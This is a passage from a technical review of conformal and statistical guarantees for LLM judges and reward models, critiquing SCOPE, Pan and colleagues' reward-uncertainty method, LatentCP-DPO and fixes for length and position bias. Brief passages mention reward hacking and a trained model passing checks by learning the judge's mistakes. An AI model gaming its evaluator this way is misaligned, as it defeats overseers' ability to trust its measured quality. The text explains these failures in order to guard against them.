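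| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

The 98.3% is weak evidence of how well the method works, because Qwen2.5-32B was already right on 89.4% of the RewardBench pairs and had to reject very few to reach 90%. On MT-Bench, every judge had to reject about half the pairs or more to reach the same target.

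Badshah and colleagues also ran Jung and colleagues' test on MT-Bench, where it accepted only 17% to 23% of the pairs. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of SCOPE's rule because Badshah and colleagues gave the older method the coarse five-vote confidence, so it could accept little beyond the unanimous verdicts. The older method also provides a stronger guarantee about individual calibration sets.

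The difference between a guarantee on average and a guarantee for a single calibration set depends on how much the error varies between splits. For Qwen2.5-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of harmful and safe responses, SCOPE's average error was 9.5% with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. If the errors were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits would have exceeded the 10% target. Part of this variation is due to chance in the test pairs, but a developer has only one calibration set and can't rely on the average over a thousand splits. For Skywork-Critic, a judge trained to compare responses, the standard deviation was 2.3 points on MT-Bench and 0.8 on RewardBench.

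### A gap in the proof

SCOPE's average guarantee doesn't follow from the published proof. The proof replaces the expected result for a new pair with the average over the calibration pairs and the new one, on the grounds that exchangeable pairs can swap places. But the threshold depends on the calibration labels and not on the new label, so swapping the new pair with a calibration pair could change the threshold. Because SCOPE chooses the threshold using the calibration labels, they may look better at that threshold than a new label would on average.

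In SCOPE, a looser threshold can raise or lower the error rate. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold may satisfy the rule when a stricter one does not, and they choose the loosest that does. With many thresholds to choose from, one may satisfy the rule by chance. Split conformal prediction avoids this problem because a higher cutoff can only add labels to a set.

SCOPE's guarantee can fail, for example when a judge is wrong on 20% of pairs and its confidence is unrelated to its errors. Then 20% of accepted labels are wrong at any threshold, so the only way to meet a 10% target is to accept nothing. But there is a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance that the ten most confident calibration labels are all correct. In those cases SCOPE finds a threshold, accepts new labels, and gets 20% of them wrong. The error rate among all the labels it ever accepts is therefore 20%, twice the target.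 A binomial test whose first threshold accepts 22 labels would pass this judge in only 0.7% of cases.

The benchmark results suggest that the failure is small when confidence separates right from wrong labels reasonably well and the calibration set has 1,000 pairs. When Badshah and colleagues instead fitted a threshold to single-order token probability, without the −1 correction, Qwen2.5-14B's error on MT-Bench was higher than with SCOPE, at 12.4% with 57% of the pairs accepted. The correction is unlikely to explain the difference, because it adds only one imaginary error, which changes the error rate by less than 0.2 points on about 570 accepted calibration labels. SCOPE's lower error probably comes from its better confidence values.

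The hardest test was JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Qwen2.5-7B was right on only 58% of the pairs, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.58. SCOPE accepted 2.3% of the pairs on average, with an average error of 5.2%. If runs that accepted nothing counted as having no error, the share of accepted labels that were wrong was higher than 5.2%. Developers with a weak judge or few calibration labels are safer with the fixed-sequence test, even though it accepts fewer labels.

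### Learned confidence and more than two responses

Both rules accept more labels if confidence is better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to improve this separation. They take the five examples used to simulate each of five annotators and prompt the judge with every non-empty subset of each annotator's examples, which works out to 155 runs per pair. The network turns the resulting probabilities into one confidence value. They train it to give verdicts that match the human label higher confidence than verdicts that don't, by at least a margin that adjusts during training.

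For Qwen2.5-72B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, the AUROC rose from 0.65 with simulated annotators to 0.71 with the learned confidence. Jin and colleagues also tested the learned confidence in two cascades on four datasets, with a target of 85% agreement. The share of runs that met the target was 2.5 to 9.3 percentage points higher than with simulated annotators, and the acceptance rate stayed the same or rose. But the share reached the guaranteed 90% in only two of the eight settings, the same two as with simulated annotators. Training the network also requires about 3,000 extra examples per dataset, six times the size of the calibration set.

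The fixed-sequence argument doesn't require confidence to rise steadily with agreement, although Jin and colleagues describe the guarantee as dependent on this pattern and attribute the missed targets to its absence. If error rates go up and down along the sequence, the test may stop too early and accept few labels, but it can choose a threshold with an error rate above the target only if it wrongly passes the strictest such threshold. With token probability as confidence, one cascade accepted 58.6% of the HH-RLHF labels and met the target in none of 1,000 runs. Irregular confidence can't explain that result if the test worked as described. The implementation may have departed from the stated procedure, or the calibration and test pairs may not have been comparable.

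*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to questions with 5, 10 or 20 candidate responses. It first uses split conformal prediction to make a shortlist. The score for each calibration question is the position of the humans' favourite response in the judge's ranking. If there are 99 calibration questions and the 90th smallest score is 3, the shortlist for a new question is the judge's top three responses. A shortlist made this way contains the humans' favourite at least 90% of the time.

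The second step picks the top-scoring response from the shortlist if it leads the runner-up by a large enough margin. Li and colleagues set this margin with the fixed-sequence test, using only calibration questions whose shortlist contains the favourite. With a 10% limit on errors in each step, they guarantee that at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the accepted picks are right.

This guarantee requires an extra assumption, for the same reason that 90% coverage doesn't mean 90% of single labels are correct. The shortlist contains the favourite for 90% of all questions, but it could omit the favourite more often among the questions that the second step accepts. Li and colleagues assume that these omissions become rarer as the lead over the runner-up grows, and they report tests that support this assumption.

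With ten candidates and GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the two-step method accepted 64% to 72% of questions across four datasets and met the 81% target in 95% to 97% of runs. Fixed-sequence testing without a shortlist accepted 50% to 58% of questions and met the target in 72% to 79% of runs. The shortlist seems to help, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because a valid single test should also have met its target in about 90% of runs.

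### Mistakes in the trusted labels

All these guarantees assume that the calibration labels are correct. Badshah and colleagues reversed a random share of them, left the test labels unchanged, and found that SCOPE accepted fewer pairs. If 5% of the labels are reversed, an observed error of 10% corresponds to a true error of 5.6%, by the flip-rate formula given earlier for preference probabilities. The measured test errors were between 4.6% and 5.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance rate on MT-Bench fell from 24.8% to 5.9%. With 10% reversed, even a perfect judge would appear wrong 10% of the time, and SCOPE accepted between 1% and 20% of the pairs, depending on the judge and benchmark.

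Random mistakes in the calibration set therefore reduce the number of accepted labels, but the error rate stays within the limit. The error rate can exceed the limit when the judge makes the same mistakes as the people who labeled the set. If both overrate long responses, for example, their shared errors count as agreement and the threshold is too low. The guarantee then applies only to agreement with these people, and the share of wrong labels can be much higher than the limit.

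### When the new pairs are different

A threshold's error guarantee applies to new pairs only if they resemble the calibration pairs. Badshah and colleagues tested this by fitting SCOPE's threshold on one benchmark and using it on another. The table gives the range of average errors across the four judges at a 10% target error rate.

| Threshold fitted on | Error on MT-Bench | Error on RewardBench | Error on Chatbot Arena |
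|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 9.8–10.0% | 3.5–5.3% | 7.9–9.9% |
| RewardBench | 15.7–19.3% | 9.8–9.9% | 14.9–20.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | 9.9–12.2% | 3.8–6.7% | 9.8–10.0% |

RewardBench is the easiest of the three benchmarks for these judges, so a confidence threshold set on it is too low for the other two. Thresholds set on the harder benchmarks keep the error rate within the target on RewardBench but reject many correct labels. Detecting a threshold that is too low requires new trusted labels, because the acceptance rate may barely change. With its RewardBench threshold, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 59.0% of the pairs on RewardBench and 59.6% on MT-Bench, but its error rate rose from 9.8% to 15.7%.

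Jung and colleagues found that new responding models had less effect. They randomly divided the models in Chatbot Arena into two groups and fitted the thresholds on responses from one group. For targets from 75% to 90%, the cascade met its target on the other group's responses in 91% to 93% of runs. At the 85% target, it accepted 55% of the pairs, compared with 63% when the models were the same. But randomly divided groups are similar in quality. A new generation of models could differ much more from the old one, for example by making fewer obvious mistakes, which would leave the judge with closer comparisons. A guarantee can fail quickly, as Kargi and Salinas found when their conformal intervals fell well short of their intended coverage on newer data.

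Ties cause a less visible mismatch between the calibration data and the pairs a developer wants to label. Badshah and colleagues removed tied pairs before calibration and testing, which is possible only after people have judged them. A developer with unlabelled pairs can't do this, so the judge will also pick winners in pairs that people would call a tie, and the 10% limit doesn't apply to those labels.

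Reweighting can correct some of these mismatches. Suppose 80% of the calibration pairs are coding questions and 20% are requests for advice. At a given threshold, the judge accepts the same share of both. Of the accepted labels, 5% are wrong for coding and 20% are wrong for advice. The overall error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20%, or 8%, which is below a 10% target. If half of the new pairs are requests for advice, the error rises to 12.5%.

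The developer can anticipate this by weighting each calibration pair by its type's share of the new data divided by its share of the calibration set. Each coding pair then counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times, and each advice pair counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. The weighted error is 12.5%, so the developer knows to choose a stricter threshold. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, and 1,000 calibration labels with these weights give about the same precision as 640 unweighted ones. The simple binomial bound also no longer applies, so a guarantee needs a different bound that accounts for the weights.

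Reweighting works only if the types are known or can be estimated, and if every type in the new data also occurs in the calibration set, because a type with no trusted labels has nothing to reweight. It also assumes that people would still label the same pair the same way. If the old annotators liked detailed answers and the new ones prefer short ones, the right labels have changed, and the developer needs calibration labels from the new annotators.

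### Groups with more errors than the average

A guarantee on the average error rate of accepted labels can hold even when one group has a much higher error rate, and pooled calibration has the same problem. In the example above, the overall error of 8% meets the target while one in five accepted advice labels is wrong, even if the mix of questions never changes and exchangeability holds.

The developer can address this by fitting a separate threshold for each group on calibration pairs from that group. With ten groups, each test needs a δ of 0.01 to keep the total risk of a bad threshold at 10%. A group then needs at least 44 accepted calibration labels to pass at a 10% target error rate, and more if any of them are wrong. A rare group with only 30 calibration labels can't pass however good the judge is, so its pairs have to go to human annotators or wait for more trusted labels. The developer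 also has to define the groups in advance, and a group such as advice can contain both easy and hard questions.

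## Does a conformal guarantee carry over into training?

A conformal threshold can limit the share of wrong labels in a training set, but the limit doesn't extend to the model trained on those labels. Three methods published in 2026 use conformal quantities in training. The first method's coverage guarantee applies to a set of generated answers, the second's to the rating of a single response, and the third's to the hidden difference in reward between two responses. Only the third method also bounds the trained model's performance, and that bound is far too loose to use.

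### Weighting pairs by the reliability of their answers

*Conformal Feedback Alignment* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model learns little from a comparison between two unreliable answers, even when the judge is sure of its preference. The method therefore weights each pair by the reliability of its answers. The model generates new answers to the prompts in a dataset, and the preference labels come from GPT-4 and AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback.

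Each answer gets a nonconformity score, which is low if the answer is typical of the model. When token probabilities are available, the score is the negative log-probability of the answer. Otherwise the method samples several answers to the prompt and computes

s(x, y) = −Freq(y) + λ₁ NE(x) − λ₂ Sim(y, y_top)

Here Freq(y) is the number of times answer y appears in the sample, NE(x) measures how varied the sample is, Sim(y, y_top) is y's similarity to the most frequent answer, and λ₁ and λ₂ are constants.

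Thresholds fitted on 100 examples per dataset turn the scores into two sets of answers for each prompt, A and B, with target coverages of 80% and 50%. The pair's weight depends on where its two answers fall:

- u = q_a if both are in set A
- u = q_b if both are in set B
- u = (q_a + q_b)/2 if they are from different sets

Chen and colleagues call q_a and q_b quantiles, but these values seem to be coverage levels, so the three weights would be 0.8, 0.5 and 0.65. The weight multiplies the pair's usual reward-model or DPO loss, so at the same margin, a weight of 0.8 produces a gradient 1.6 times as large as a weight of 0.5.

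Assuming exchangeability, conformal sets with 80% coverage are guaranteed to include a correct answer for at least 80% of prompts. The guarantee doesn't limit how many of the other answers in a set are wrong. If every set held ten answers, and 80% of the sets held exactly one correct answer and the rest held none, coverage would be 80% but only 8% of the answers would be correct.

Higher coverage usually requires a larger set, which admits less typical answers, but Chen and colleagues treat the set with higher coverage as more reliable. If both sets come from the same scores, the 50% set lies inside the 80% set, so a pair of answers from the 50% set fits both of the first two cases. The method's rationale makes sense only if the most typical answers get the highest weight.

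### Reliable answers, unreliable labels

Even with that reading, the weight can be high for a doubtful label and lower for an obvious one. The next table lists hypothetical quality scores for three pairs and how often a judge would prefer the better answer under the Bradley-Terry model.

| Pair | Scores | Probability of preferring the better answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two good answers | 2.0 and 1.9 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
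| A good and a bad answer | 2.0 and −1.0 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Two bad answers | −1.0 and −1.1 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The label comparing the two good answers is nearly random but has the most influence on training, as with the necklace pair from earlier.

The sampling-based score makes such pairs more likely. An answer scores well if it resembles the most frequent answer, so two high-scoring answers tend to resemble each other. Because the method depends on repeated answers, Chen and colleagues also sample at a low temperature of 0.15, which makes answers less varied.

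The weights might still help for a different reason. DPO makes the chosen answer more likely, so a pair with a sound chosen answer may be a better training example even if its label is doubtful. The weight would then measure how useful the pair is for training rather than confidence in the preference.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Llama2-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with three datasets: answers to questions from WebGPT, general instructions, and summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the language model using scores from a reward model. GPT-4o rated the results from 0 to 100 for accuracy, relevance, completeness and expression.

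The weighted version had a higher average score in all 18 comparisons, by 0.31 to 1.62 points. The average gain was 0.98 points with DPO and 0.73 with PPO. The largest gain, 1.62 points, was for Llama2-7B trained with DPO on summaries, where unweighted DPO had added only 1.77 points to the starting model's score. In direct comparisons on summaries, GPT-4o chose the weighted model's summary over the unweighted DPO model's in 56% to 64% of cases.

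The scores have no error bars, so it is unclear how much they would vary between training runs. The consistent direction is some evidence of a real effect, but the 18 comparisons are not independent because they share datasets, starting models and a judge.

The comparison that matters most for preference labels is much smaller. Chen and colleagues compared their weights with several that measure uncertainty about the preference itself, using only Llama2-7B and the summaries. Their method scored highest in a chart, although their introduction claims only "comparable performance" with such methods. Weighting by the judge's stated confidence did worse than ordinary DPO, which fits the earlier finding that stated confidence often fails to identify wrong labels. They left combining answer reliability with preference confidence to future work.

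### An interval around a rating

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use conformal prediction to estimate how far a reward model's score for one response may be off. They train the model on ratings instead of preference pairs and treat those ratings as the true reward. The ratings are helpfulness scores in HelpSteer, overall scores in UltraFeedback and severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF.

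The reward model predicts K + 1 quantiles of a response's rating, which divide the possible ratings into K intervals with equal predicted probability. Training uses the pinball loss, which penalises errors in the two directions differently:

loss = τ max(0, r − q) + (1 − τ) max(0, q − r)

Here r is the rating and q is the predicted quantile at level τ. At τ = 0.9, the loss for a prediction one point too low is nine times the loss for one that is one point too high, so the best prediction is the value that 90% of ratings fall below. The median is the response's reward.

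For every m, the conformal step finds the narrowest run of m neighbouring intervals. A calibration response's score is the smallest m whose run includes its rating. These scores determine a cutoff as in split conformal prediction, with a coverage target of 90%. If the cutoff is 9, a new response gets the narrowest run of nine intervals. Standard conformalized quantile regression, which Pan and colleagues use only as a baseline, instead predicts a lower and an upper quantile and adjusts both by the same constant.

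Their theorem is that the final interval contains the true rating at least 90% of the time if the calibration responses and the new one are exchangeable. But the proof also requires each run to contain all the shorter ones, which isn't always true. If four neighbouring intervals have widths of 1, 3, 1.5 and 1.5, the shortest single interval is the first, but the shortest run of two is the last two. A rating in the first interval has a score of 1, yet a cutoff of 2 would exclude it. This can't happen if the predicted distribution has a single peak, but it could have two if annotators split into two camps.

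Even a valid interval for each response's rating gives only a weak guarantee about a preference label. If each interval misses its rating at most 10% of the time, both intervals contain their ratings for at least 80% of pairs. When both do and the intervals don't overlap, the response with the higher interval has the higher rating. But the misses can concentrate on pairs whose intervals don't overlap, just as the errors of conformal sets can concentrate on sets with a single label. If 40% of pairs have intervals that don't overlap, up to half of the labels for those pairs could be wrong.

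### From interval widths to reinforcement learning

Pan and colleagues use the intervals to modify GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has the language model write several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. Ordinary GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response. The new version is

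advantage = [s² / (s² + v_i)] × (r_i − μ) / s

where r_i is the response's reward, μ is the group mean, v_i is a noise variance based on the width of the response's interval, and s² is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise variance. A wide interval means a large v_i and therefore a smaller advantage.

In an example from Pan and colleagues, a padded, repetitive response gets a reward of 20 and a concise, helpful one gets 8. The four responses have a mean reward of 9, so ordinary GRPO gives the padded response an advantage of 1.66 and the helpful one −0.15. If the noise variance is 100 for the padded response and 1 for the other three, the new formula reduces the padded response's advantage to 0.40, but the helpful response's also falls, to −0.22. The padded response still raises the group mean, so training still discourages the helpful one, slightly more than before.

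Too much uncertainty about one response can also cancel the training signal for its whole group. If the noise variance of the padded response were above about 173, the average noise would exceed the total variance. The formula would then replace s² with a tiny positive number, and all four advantages would fall to nearly 0. For a normal distribution, the standard deviation is half the interval's width divided by the normal quantile. Pan and colleagues use the full width, which makes the variance four times too large and this cancellation more likely.

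The paper tests none of this. Its abstract claims less reward hacking (exploitation of the reward model's errors) and better alignment, but the experiments only measure how well the reward model predicts ratings. They don't report the coverage of the intervals or include any reinforcement learning. The limitations section lists broader tests of online training as future work.

The prediction results are good. For each method, Pan and colleagues measured R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain, on the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty.

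| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Standard conformalized quantile regression | 0.409 | 0.623 | 0.881 |
| Best baseline | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The lead over the best baseline is only 0.016 to 0.030, reported without error bars. Each method also made its own predictions, so a higher R² may come from better predictions instead of better uncertainty estimates.

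Reinforcement learning would also undermine exchangeability. The calibration responses come from a fixed dataset, while training keeps changing the model's responses to increase their reward. The model may start producing kinds of response that the reward model scores too highly but with a narrow interval, and the formula would then leave their advantages almost unchanged. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift could make the intervals less reliable.

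### Calibrating a reward that nobody observes

In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to bound the reward difference behind preference labels. No dataset records this difference, so they can't compare predictions with it directly and instead infer it from conformal sets of labels.

The method trains a preliminary model with DPO on some of the labelled pairs and uses its probabilities to fit a conformal cutoff on the rest. Each new pair gets a set that contains label A, label B, both or neither. Averaged over pairs, the probability that this set misses the pair's label is at most γ. If more than a share α of pairs had a miss probability above γ/α, the average would exceed γ. So at least a share 1 − α of pairs have a miss probability of at most γ/α.

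The Bradley-Terry model turns this limit into a range of reward differences. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues set γ to 0.04 and α to 0.3, so γ/α is 0.133. If the set is {A}, they assume that people choose B at most 13.3% of the time. The reward difference in favour of A is then at least log(0.867/0.133), or 1.87. If the set contains both labels or neither, any difference is possible. With these settings, the range contains the true difference at least 70% of the time.

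This works for an unobserved reward because, for a single pair, the reward difference is another way to write the probability that an annotator chooses A. The method therefore calibrates agreement with the next annotator from the same pool. If the reward is meant to represent something else, such as medical accuracy, the guarantee depends on how closely the labels follow that quality.

Liu and colleagues quantify this dependence. Let Δ be the average gap between the actual probability of a label and the probability implied by the true reward. The range then misses the true difference with probability at most

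α (1 + Δ/γ)

Suppose people should choose the better response 95% of the time, but 10% of the labels are reversed at random. The observed probability is 86%, so Δ is 0.09. With the settings above, the limit rises from 30% to 97.5%, which leaves almost nothing of the guarantee. A bias shared by all the annotators would also increase Δ, and no one could detect it from the labels alone.

Actual coverage is often higher than the guarantee requires. In a simulation with known rewards and an α of 0.3, the ranges contained the true rewards 97.5% of the time, compared with the guaranteed 70%. Such wide ranges are likely to contain the true reward, but the model can learn less from them.

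### Training for the worst case

The final model trains on new pairs without labels. For each pair, the method considers every reward difference in the range and maximises the model's expected log-likelihood under the worst one. If z is the model's margin in favour of A and ε stands for γ/α, the objective is

- log σ(z) − ε max(z, 0) if the set is {A}
- log σ(−|z|) if the set contains both labels or neither

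The case {B} mirrors {A}. For a positive margin, the first line equals (1 − ε) log σ(z) + ε log σ(−z), which is the objective for a soft label of 1 − ε. With an ε of 0.133, training pulls the model's probability for A towards 0.867 rather than 1. The second line is highest at a margin of 0, so training pulls the model towards indifference on unresolved pairs.

Liu and colleagues also bound how much worse the trained model is than the best possible one. They measure performance as the average reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. With a chosen probability of at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most a constant times the sum of three errors:

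- the error that remains because the available models can't represent the true rewards exactly
- the error from conformal uncertainty, which grows with the share of unresolved pairs
- the estimation error, (d + log(2/δ))/n, where d measures the complexity of the models and n is the number of unlabelled pairs

A smaller γ makes the soft labels more confident but leaves more pairs unresolved, so it can increase or reduce the second error.

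The bound shows which errors shrink with more data, but its constant is so large that the bound doesn't limit the shortfall in practice. For pairwise labels, Liu and colleagues' formula gives a constant of more than 11,000, which is divided by 2β and multiplied by a factor for how well the training pairs represent the model's responses. If that factor is 1, β is 0.1 and the three errors add up to 0.01, the bound still allows a shortfall of over 560 reward points. A difference of 5 points already means people prefer the higher-reward response 99% of the time.

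### A bias that more data can't remove

Unlabelled pairs reduce the estimation error but not the conformal one. Liu and colleagues prove that in some cases, with a probability of at least 1/16, the shortfall is at least a positive constant times

d/n + (1 − 2ε)² (γ + 1/n_cal)

where n_cal is the number of calibration pairs. The first term disappears as n grows, but the second doesn't depend on n.

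A second proof uses one prompt with two responses. Suppose people prefer response A 69% of the time, a margin of 0.8. With an ε of 0.133, the method can only learn a margin of 1.87, 0 or −1.87, depending on the conformal set, so its probability for A is 0.87, 0.50 or 0.13, however much data it has. Ordinary DPO could get arbitrarily close to 0.69 with enough labels.

The remaining bias can be small. In a simulation with pairwise labels, the average shortfall fell from 0.000566 with 128 unlabelled pairs to 0.000027 with about a million, where it levelled off.

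The gains on real data are small too. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on rankings of six responses. Their new method chose the better of two responses 66.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% for ordinary DPO, and its conformal sets of possible rankings were 2.8% smaller on average. An adapted version of Chen and colleagues' weighting did no better than ordinary DPO on either measure, though this version used fixed responses instead of generating new ones.

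On human preferences from HelpSteer2, with a much smaller model, the new method reached 59.7% accuracy and ordinary DPO reached 58.4%. These are averages over three training runs, tested on 1,200 pairs, so the difference could be due to chance. After a new calibration with a 90% target, the trained model's prediction sets covered 89% of the labels, but only about a third of the sets contained a single label. If no set was empty, about a third of those single labels were wrong.

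The method helped more when labels were noisy and training was long. Liu and colleagues reversed 20% of the training labels and continued training past the point where ordinary DPO began to overfit. Between the fourth and eighth pass through the data, DPO's test accuracy fell from 57.1% to 54.1%, while the new method stayed near 57.4%. Stopping DPO after the fourth pass would have given most of this benefit without conformal sets.

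### What would count as a guarantee for the trained model

A guarantee about the trained model has to be about the model's own responses. The developer could define an error, such as a dangerous medical claim, and set a limit on how often responses may contain it. After training, they would freeze the model, have it answer new prompts drawn from those it will face in use, and have trusted annotators check the answers. If 299 independent answers contain no such error, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

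The same approach works for preferences. If annotators compare the trained model with its predecessor on 200 new prompts and prefer the trained model on 130, the developer can be 95% confident that its true win rate is at least 59%. Neither result depends on how the model was trained, so the developer can weight the training labels in any way that works.

A developer choosing among several versions of the model can use the fixed-sequence test from the previous section, starting with the version they expect to be safest.

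If the judge that labelled the training data also checks the model's answers, the model can pass the checks by learning the judge's mistakes. The guarantee applies only to the frozen model, so another round of training requires new answers and new checks.

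## How are a judge's systematic biases estimated and removed?

A model can learn a judge's mistakes only if they follow a pattern, such as a preference for long responses. A pattern like this is a bias, and unlike random noise, it doesn't average out when the judge repeats the comparison. If each verdict independently has a 30% chance of being wrong, the majority of five verdicts is wrong only 16% of the time. But a judge that picks a padded response because of its length will probably pick the same response all five times.

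A bias can also make the judge confident in a wrong label. Suppose people prefer a short response to a long one by a margin of 1, but a reward model adds 3 points to the long one for its length. The model scores the long response 2 points higher, with a confidence of 0.88, although people would choose it only 27% of the time. Temperature scaling with a T of 2 lowers the confidence to 0.73 but leaves the label wrong. To correct the label, a developer has to estimate the 3-point bias and subtract it.

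Repeating the comparison doesn't reliably expose such errors either. Badshah and colleagues sampled five verdicts per pair from two Qwen2.5 judges and measured confidence as the share that agreed. In five of six combinations of judge and benchmark, this confidence was no better than chance at finding wrong labels. The majority verdict was up to 10 points more accurate than the judge's usual one. Voting alone can't easily explain this gain, because the majority of five samples is usually the verdict to which the judge already assigned a higher probability.

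### Position: judging the pair in both orders

Position bias is the easiest to remove, because a developer can swap the two responses and run the judge again. Bidirectional Preference Entropy, the confidence measure used in SCOPE, is built on this swap. Suppose the judge gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second. The first order alone would give the label "A" with a confidence of 0.9, and the second would give "B" with a confidence of 0.6. The method averages the two probabilities for A:

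p̄ = (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65

The label is therefore "A", with a confidence of 0.65. The method then turns the average into an uncertainty score, the binary entropy:

s = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

This score is 0 when p̄ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when p̄ is 0.5. In the example it is about 0.65. SCOPE accepts a label if its score is below the conformal threshold. Ranking pairs by entropy reverses their ranking by confidence, so all the improvement comes from the averaging.

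A simpler method, swap agreement, only checks whether the judge picks the same response in both orders. It treats a pair with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.95 the same as one with 0.55 and 0.55, because both pairs have matching verdicts. The table shows Badshah and colleagues' results for each method, averaged over four judges and three benchmarks.

| Confidence measure | Picks that are right | ECE | AUROC |
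|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, one order | 79.1% | 0.181 | 0.725 |
| Stated confidence, one order | 79.1% | 0.129 | 0.480 |
| Swap agreement | 80.6% | 0.153 | 0.703 |
| Bidirectional Preference Entropy | 80.6% | 0.129 | 0.750 |

Bidirectional Preference Entropy had a higher AUROC than token probability, and better ECE and AUROC than swap agreement, in all twelve combinations. Its AUROC gain over token probability ranged from 0.001 to 0.073. The gain was largest for Qwen2.5-14B and close to zero for Llama-3.1-70B on two of the benchmarks.

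Stated confidence still had a lower ECE in seven of the twelve model-benchmark pairs: all three benchmarks for both Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-70B, and Chatbot Arena for Qwen2.5-7B. But its low AUROC makes it a poor choice for filtering.

The second order doesn't always improve ranking. For Skywork-Critic, AUROC fell from 0.816 to 0.795 on RewardBench and from 0.711 to 0.703 on Chatbot Arena. It also fell for Qwen2.5-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, from 0.671 to 0.648. ECE improved in all three cases.

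Averaging the probabilities from the two orders also lowers confidence when the orders disagree, beyond what removing the bias requires. If coming first adds a constant to a response's log-odds, averaging the log-odds cancels that constant exactly. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41, and their average corresponds to a probability of 0.71. Averaging the probabilities directly gives 0.65. The lower confidence may be sensible, but a judge that gives 0.65 in both orders gets the same confidence as one whose preference changes with the order.

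Swapping the order of the responses corrects each pair separately, so it works even if the position bias is stronger for some prompts than for others. But it cancels only the effect of order. A bias toward longer responses remains, because a padded response is equally long in either position.

### Length: subtracting what length predicts

For length, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, proposed a correction that needs no human labels and no retraining. They assume that a reward model's score is the sum of the response's quality and a term that depends only on its length:

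r(x) = quality(x) + b(length of x)

To estimate the second term, they take a large batch of scored responses and work out the typical score at each length. The simple version averages the scores of all responses of similar length. The better version, locally weighted regression, fits a separate line around each length. Responses close to that length count most, and repeated fits reduce the influence of outliers. If r̂(L) is the score this curve predicts for length L, the corrected margin is

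m_corrected = [r(A) − r(B)] − [r̂(L_A) − r̂(L_B)]

Suppose response A has 2,000 characters and a score of 3.0, and response B has 800 characters and a score of 2.4. If the typical scores at these lengths are 2.5 and 1.5, subtracting them changes A's margin over B from 0.6 to −0.4. The label switches from A with a confidence of 0.65 to B with a confidence of 0.60.

The same idea works for an LLM judge that compares two responses directly. Huang and colleagues converted GPT-4's probabilities into margins and predicted each margin from the difference in length between the two responses.

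Across 33 reward models, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length on RewardBench from 0.29 to 0.02. A flat penalty of 0.001 points per character only reduced it to 0.21. The same penalty is too strong for models whose scores have a small range and too weak for others. Applying the flat penalty first and then the regression raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.11 points on average, although four models got worse, by about a point at most.

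Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to choose the training pairs for DPO. The resulting models' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval were about 7 to 9.5 points higher than with the original scores. These win rates adjust for response length, so the test favours a method that discourages long responses.

### When length is a sign of quality

The correction assumes that responses of different lengths are equally good on average, which is false for many prompts. If a user asks for ten gift ideas, a response with three ideas is shorter and worse. Suppose longer responses to such prompts deserve 0.5 points more on average and the reward model gives them 1 point more. The regression treats the whole point as bias, so the corrected scores undervalue long responses by 0.5 points, as much as the original scores overvalued them.

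Trusted labels can separate the two. A developer can extend Platt scaling with a term for length and fit the constants a and c to human preferences:

P(people prefer A) = σ(a·m + c·(L_A − L_B))

If c is 0, length doesn't help predict people's preferences once the margin is known, so the scores need no length correction, even if they rise with length. A negative c means that the reward model gives length too much weight, and a positive c means too little.

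*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people more directly. It studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (here, excessive agreement with the user). GPT-4o rewrote a response to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites keeps the side effects of rewriting from distorting the test. Each feature had 100 pairs, with three human judgments per pair. Four reward models and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared the same pairs.

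How often a model prefers a feature doesn't by itself show how biased it is, because people may prefer that feature too. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people also liked the lists, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. They chose the longer version much less often, 60.1% of the time, yet disagreed with people more. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the majority on more than half the pairs. The LLM judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

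Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this miscalibration, but it is an error rate and doesn't depend on how confident the models were.

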